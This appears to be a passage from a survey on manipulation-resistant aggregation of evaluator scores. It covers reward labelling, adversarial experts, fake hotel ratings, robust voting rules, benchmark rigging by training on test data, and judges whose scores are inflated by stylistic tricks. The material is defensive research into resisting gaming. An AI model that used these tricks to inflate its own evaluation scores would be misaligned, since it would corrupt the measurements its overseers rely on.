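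For reward signals, the most serious limit is that strategyproofness makes evaluators honest about the score they want a response to get, not about its quality. If an evaluator wants the response to score as high as possible, its preferences have a single peak at 10, so its "truthful" report is 10.

People who label training data can have similar incentives, although they usually compare responses instead of scoring them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that standard training on human preferences is not strategyproof, because a labeller can steer the model by changing how often they choose each response. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a separate reward function for each labeller and takes the median of each parameter. This method is only approximately strategyproof, because its estimates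 contain errors and it deliberately makes pessimistic choices within their margins of error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that strengthening the incentives for honesty reduces the quality of the trained model.

### Evaluators who want the panel to be wrong

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study evaluators who try to mislead. Each of n experts reports pass or fail, and k of them are adversaries who know the right answer, see the honest reports and can collude. The rule uses the number of passes to estimate the probability that the right answer is a pass. Its regret is how much its error exceeds that of an observer who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

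If errors count in proportion to their size, the best rule is the k-trimmed mean, provided that adversaries are not too common. It returns 0 if at most k experts report a pass, 1 if at least n − k do, and otherwise

(x − k)/(n − 2k).

Suppose honest experts are right 80% of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The worst-case regret is 0.20 without adversaries, 0.225 if 10% of the experts are adversaries and 0.267 if 20% are. Adding experts does not reduce it, because the honest experts may all make the same mistakes. The rule also requires knowing k, and the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the assumed value.

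Guo and Kong tested these rules on 100 image classifiers plus adversaries that always contradicted the majority. A randomised version of the trimmed mean and an ordinary majority vote were each right about 96% of the time. When the adversaries were few and answered at random, the rule that Guo and Kong derived for squared error was too cautious, and the plain average beat it.

### Fake ratings and limits on influence

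Garcin and colleagues also measured how many fake ratings it takes to change a hotel's rank. They collected about 66,000 reviews of 400 hotels in four cities and added ratings of 5 to one hotel at a time until its rank changed. Averaged over the cities, this took only 2 fake ratings with a weighted mean that favoured recent reviews, about 5 with the mean, 15 with the mode and 19 with the median.

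The median's advantage may come partly from its coarseness. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so many of the 100 hotels in each city must have had the same median, and the researchers ranked tied hotels by their number of reviews. The median therefore gave less information about which hotel was better. Garcin and colleagues add that a ranking that responds easily to new reviews may give hotels more reason to improve.

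The median offers no protection if the only evaluator of a response is malicious. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) consider systems with so many items that most participants score only a few. They require that removing any one participant's scores change each result by at most L. F malicious participants can then shift a result by at most F·L, even if nobody else has scored the item. Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement for any L.

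Their quadratically regularised median does. It measures scores from a default value and returns the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − x_i|.

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the result towards the default, and its slope rises by 1/L for each unit that z moves. Removing one participant can move the minimum by at most L, because that participant's term has a slope of at most 1. Unless the minimum coincides with one of the scores, it differs from the default by L times the difference between the number of scores above it and the number below it.

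Suppose the default is 5 and the limit L is 0.5. A lone evaluator who reports 10 raises the result only to 5.5. The seven scores of the running example give 5.9, close to their median of 6.0. With L = 0.1, the same scores give only 5.5, because a tighter limit requires more participants to move the result away from the default.

This rule is also a median with phantom voters. For n participants, the phantoms lie at −nL, −(n − 2)L and so on up to nL, measured from the default. Therefore, a participant who scores one item and has single-peaked preferences cannot gain by misreporting. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their full system, which also puts participants' scores on a common scale, is strategyproof.

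Their Lipschitz-robustified mean limits influence by clipping every score to within nL/4 of a centre and averaging the results. The centre is a regularised median with a limit of L/4. In the running example with L = 0.5, the centre is 5.625 and the permitted range is 4.75 to 6.5, so the 10 becomes 6.5 and the result is 6.03.

The permitted range widens as more people take part. If all scores lie within Δ of the default, the rule gives the ordinary mean once there are 8Δ/L participants. For a scale from 0 to 10 with a default of 5 and L = 0.5, that is 80 participants. At that point, participants can again benefit from exaggerating their scores, although each can move the mean by only about an eighth of a point.

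### The cost of raising each rule

A developer who wants a higher score for its model may try to influence the evaluators. Suppose the seventh evaluator in the running example is honest and gives 6.3, so the mean and the median are both 6.0. The table shows the fewest evaluators the developer has to influence and, separately, the smallest total increase in their scores.

| Increase in the result | Mean: evaluators | Mean: total points | Median: evaluators | Median: total points |
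|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 7.0 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 14.0 | 4 | 7.0 |

The developer can raise the mean by half a point with one large change, but has to change three scores to raise the median by the same amount. Raising the median still always takes fewer points in total. Raising the mean of n scores by d takes nd points, however the developer distributes them. Raising the median by d takes at most d points from each of (n + 1)/2 evaluators, and less from those whose scores are already above the median.

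Whether the mean or the median is harder to manipulate depends on how the developer influences the scores. The median is at least as hard to manipulate as the mean if each evaluator has a fixed price, as with bribery or hacking. It is easier to manipulate than the mean if the developer uses small tricks, such as a more confident tone, that raise many scores slightly.

The median responds one for one to a small change in the middle score, but the developer has to know whose score that is. To raise the median by 0.1 through the harshest evaluator, the developer has to raise that evaluator's score by 0.7 points, the same as for the mean. The trimmed mean with k = 1 doesn't depend as heavily on any one score. One evaluator can raise it by at most 0.16 and two by at most 0.98. Raising the minimum by a full point requires six evaluators to change their scores, but by only 2.9 points in total.

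### Manipulating a leaderboard

Developers can raise their models' positions on public leaderboards by training on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each dataset in a benchmark as a voter and calculates how many datasets a developer must train on to put a given model first. It compares the mean and the median with two rules that use only rankings. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a dataset, averaged over all datasets. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the datasets.

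When models are ranked by mean score, the easiest way to move up is to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement. A model that trails by an average of 2 points over 57 datasets needs 114 points in total, so gains of 40 on three datasets are enough. If the ranking uses the median, improving on a dataset helps only if the model's score there rises past the highest median among its rivals. A model that already passes this threshold on 20 of the 57 datasets needs to pass it on nine more, whatever the size of the gains.

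The researchers did the calculation for every model on two leaderboards. The table shows how many datasets the typical (median) model would need.

| Rule | MMLU (57 datasets, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The median was harder to manipulate than the mean on MMLU but slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard. Mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks. A model that already beats 90% of its rivals on a dataset can add at most 10 percentage points to its win rate there, however much its score rises.

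Typical models are often far from first place, so these figures are less informative about the leaders. On MMLU, training on five datasets or fewer would put 14% of models first under the mean, 9% under the median and 5% under each of the other two rules. Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training on a dataset gives a perfect score on it and does no harm elsewhere, which makes manipulation easier than it usually is. A disadvantage of mean win rate is that adding or removing a model can change the order of the others. HELM, the project behind the MMLU leaderboard, used the mean score for a newer leaderboard in 2025 partly for this reason.

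### Choosing weights when developers respond

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask how much weight each benchmark item should have if developers direct their effort towards whatever raises the total. They use a principal-agent model, in which one party sets a reward and another chooses how hard to work for it. For a benchmark with a single item, the calculation is as follows:

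1. The designer gives the item a weight v. The developer's best response raises the score by xv, where x is larger for items that are cheaper to improve, and the effort costs xv²/2.
2. The score also contains random noise with variance s. A developer with risk aversion r treats this as an extra cost of rsv²/2.
3. If each point of improvement is worth w to society, the total benefit is wxv − xv²/2 − rsv²/2.
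4. This is largest when v = wx/(x + rs).

With w = 1 and x = 1, the best weight is 0.8 if rs is 0.25 and 0.5 if rs is 1. Valuable and easily improved items should therefore get more weight, and noisy items less.

The formula gives a high weight to items that are easy to improve. The model can represent gaming only through w, which should be zero if a higher score has no value. A designer who mistakes gaming for real progress will therefore give the most weight to the items that are easiest to game.

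Haupt and colleagues estimated the three quantities for questions from several common benchmarks. They based the value of each question on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. Mathematics benchmarks did poorly by this measure, though a survey of scientists might have given a different result. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions, reinforcement learning on a third, and additional pretraining on 14%. Weighting the questions equally would therefore steer developers towards fine-tuning.

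### Manipulating what every evaluator sees

A competitor may not need to influence any evaluator if it can change what they measure. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies payments to landowners for storing carbon in soil. Models estimate the carbon from the light that the soil reflects, and most of them give higher readings when the soil is dry. A landowner who dries the site before the measurement raises nearly all the readings at once, so the median rises too, because it is only reliable when most readings are uncorrupted.

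The defence relies on differences between the models. Song and colleagues assume that model i reports

Y_i = θ + α_i s + noise,

where θ is the true value, s is the amount of manipulation and α_i is the model's known sensitivity to it. Suppose two models have sensitivities of 1 and 0.2 and report 30 and 22. The difference of 8 implies that s = 8/0.8 = 10, so the true value is 20. If both sensitivities were equal, manipulation would look exactly like a higher true value. The researchers prove that a payment rule which uses only the reports, and never pays an honest landowner less for more carbon, can then no longer make honesty the landowner's strictly best choice.

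Estimating s also amplifies ordinary noise. If each report has independent noise of variance σ², the joint estimate in this example has a variance of 1.63σ², compared with 0.5σ² for the mean.

Song and colleagues measured the noise and sensitivity of eight models on 37,280 soil samples, then simulated manipulation. At the full level of manipulation, drying doubled the most sensitive model's expected reading.

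| Rule | Average error, no manipulation | Average error, full manipulation | Bias, full manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 58% | +53% |
| Mean weighted by precision | 24% | 61% | +57% |
| Median | 28% | 61% | +55% |
| Joint estimate | 57% | 57% | −1.3% |

Without manipulation, the simple averages had less than half the error of the joint estimate. Under full manipulation, they were heavily biased, but their average error was only slightly larger than the joint estimate's. The joint estimate is therefore most useful for total payments across many sites, where random errors mostly cancel but bias does not. It offers little advantage for judging a single site.

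Another option is to pay according to the more accurate weighted mean and take a deposit from landowners whose readings suggest manipulation. But at a 5% false alarm rate, the test detects only 7.7% of cases in which s is 20% of the true value, so the deposit would have to be about 37 times the landowner's gain from cheating to deter it.

A developer could try the same method on a panel of judges by adding irrelevant text to sample answers and measuring how much each judge's score rises. These measurements provide the outside information needed to detect a partly shared error. They protect only against tricks the developer has measured, and Song and colleagues warn that a manipulator can look for one that affects every evaluator about equally.
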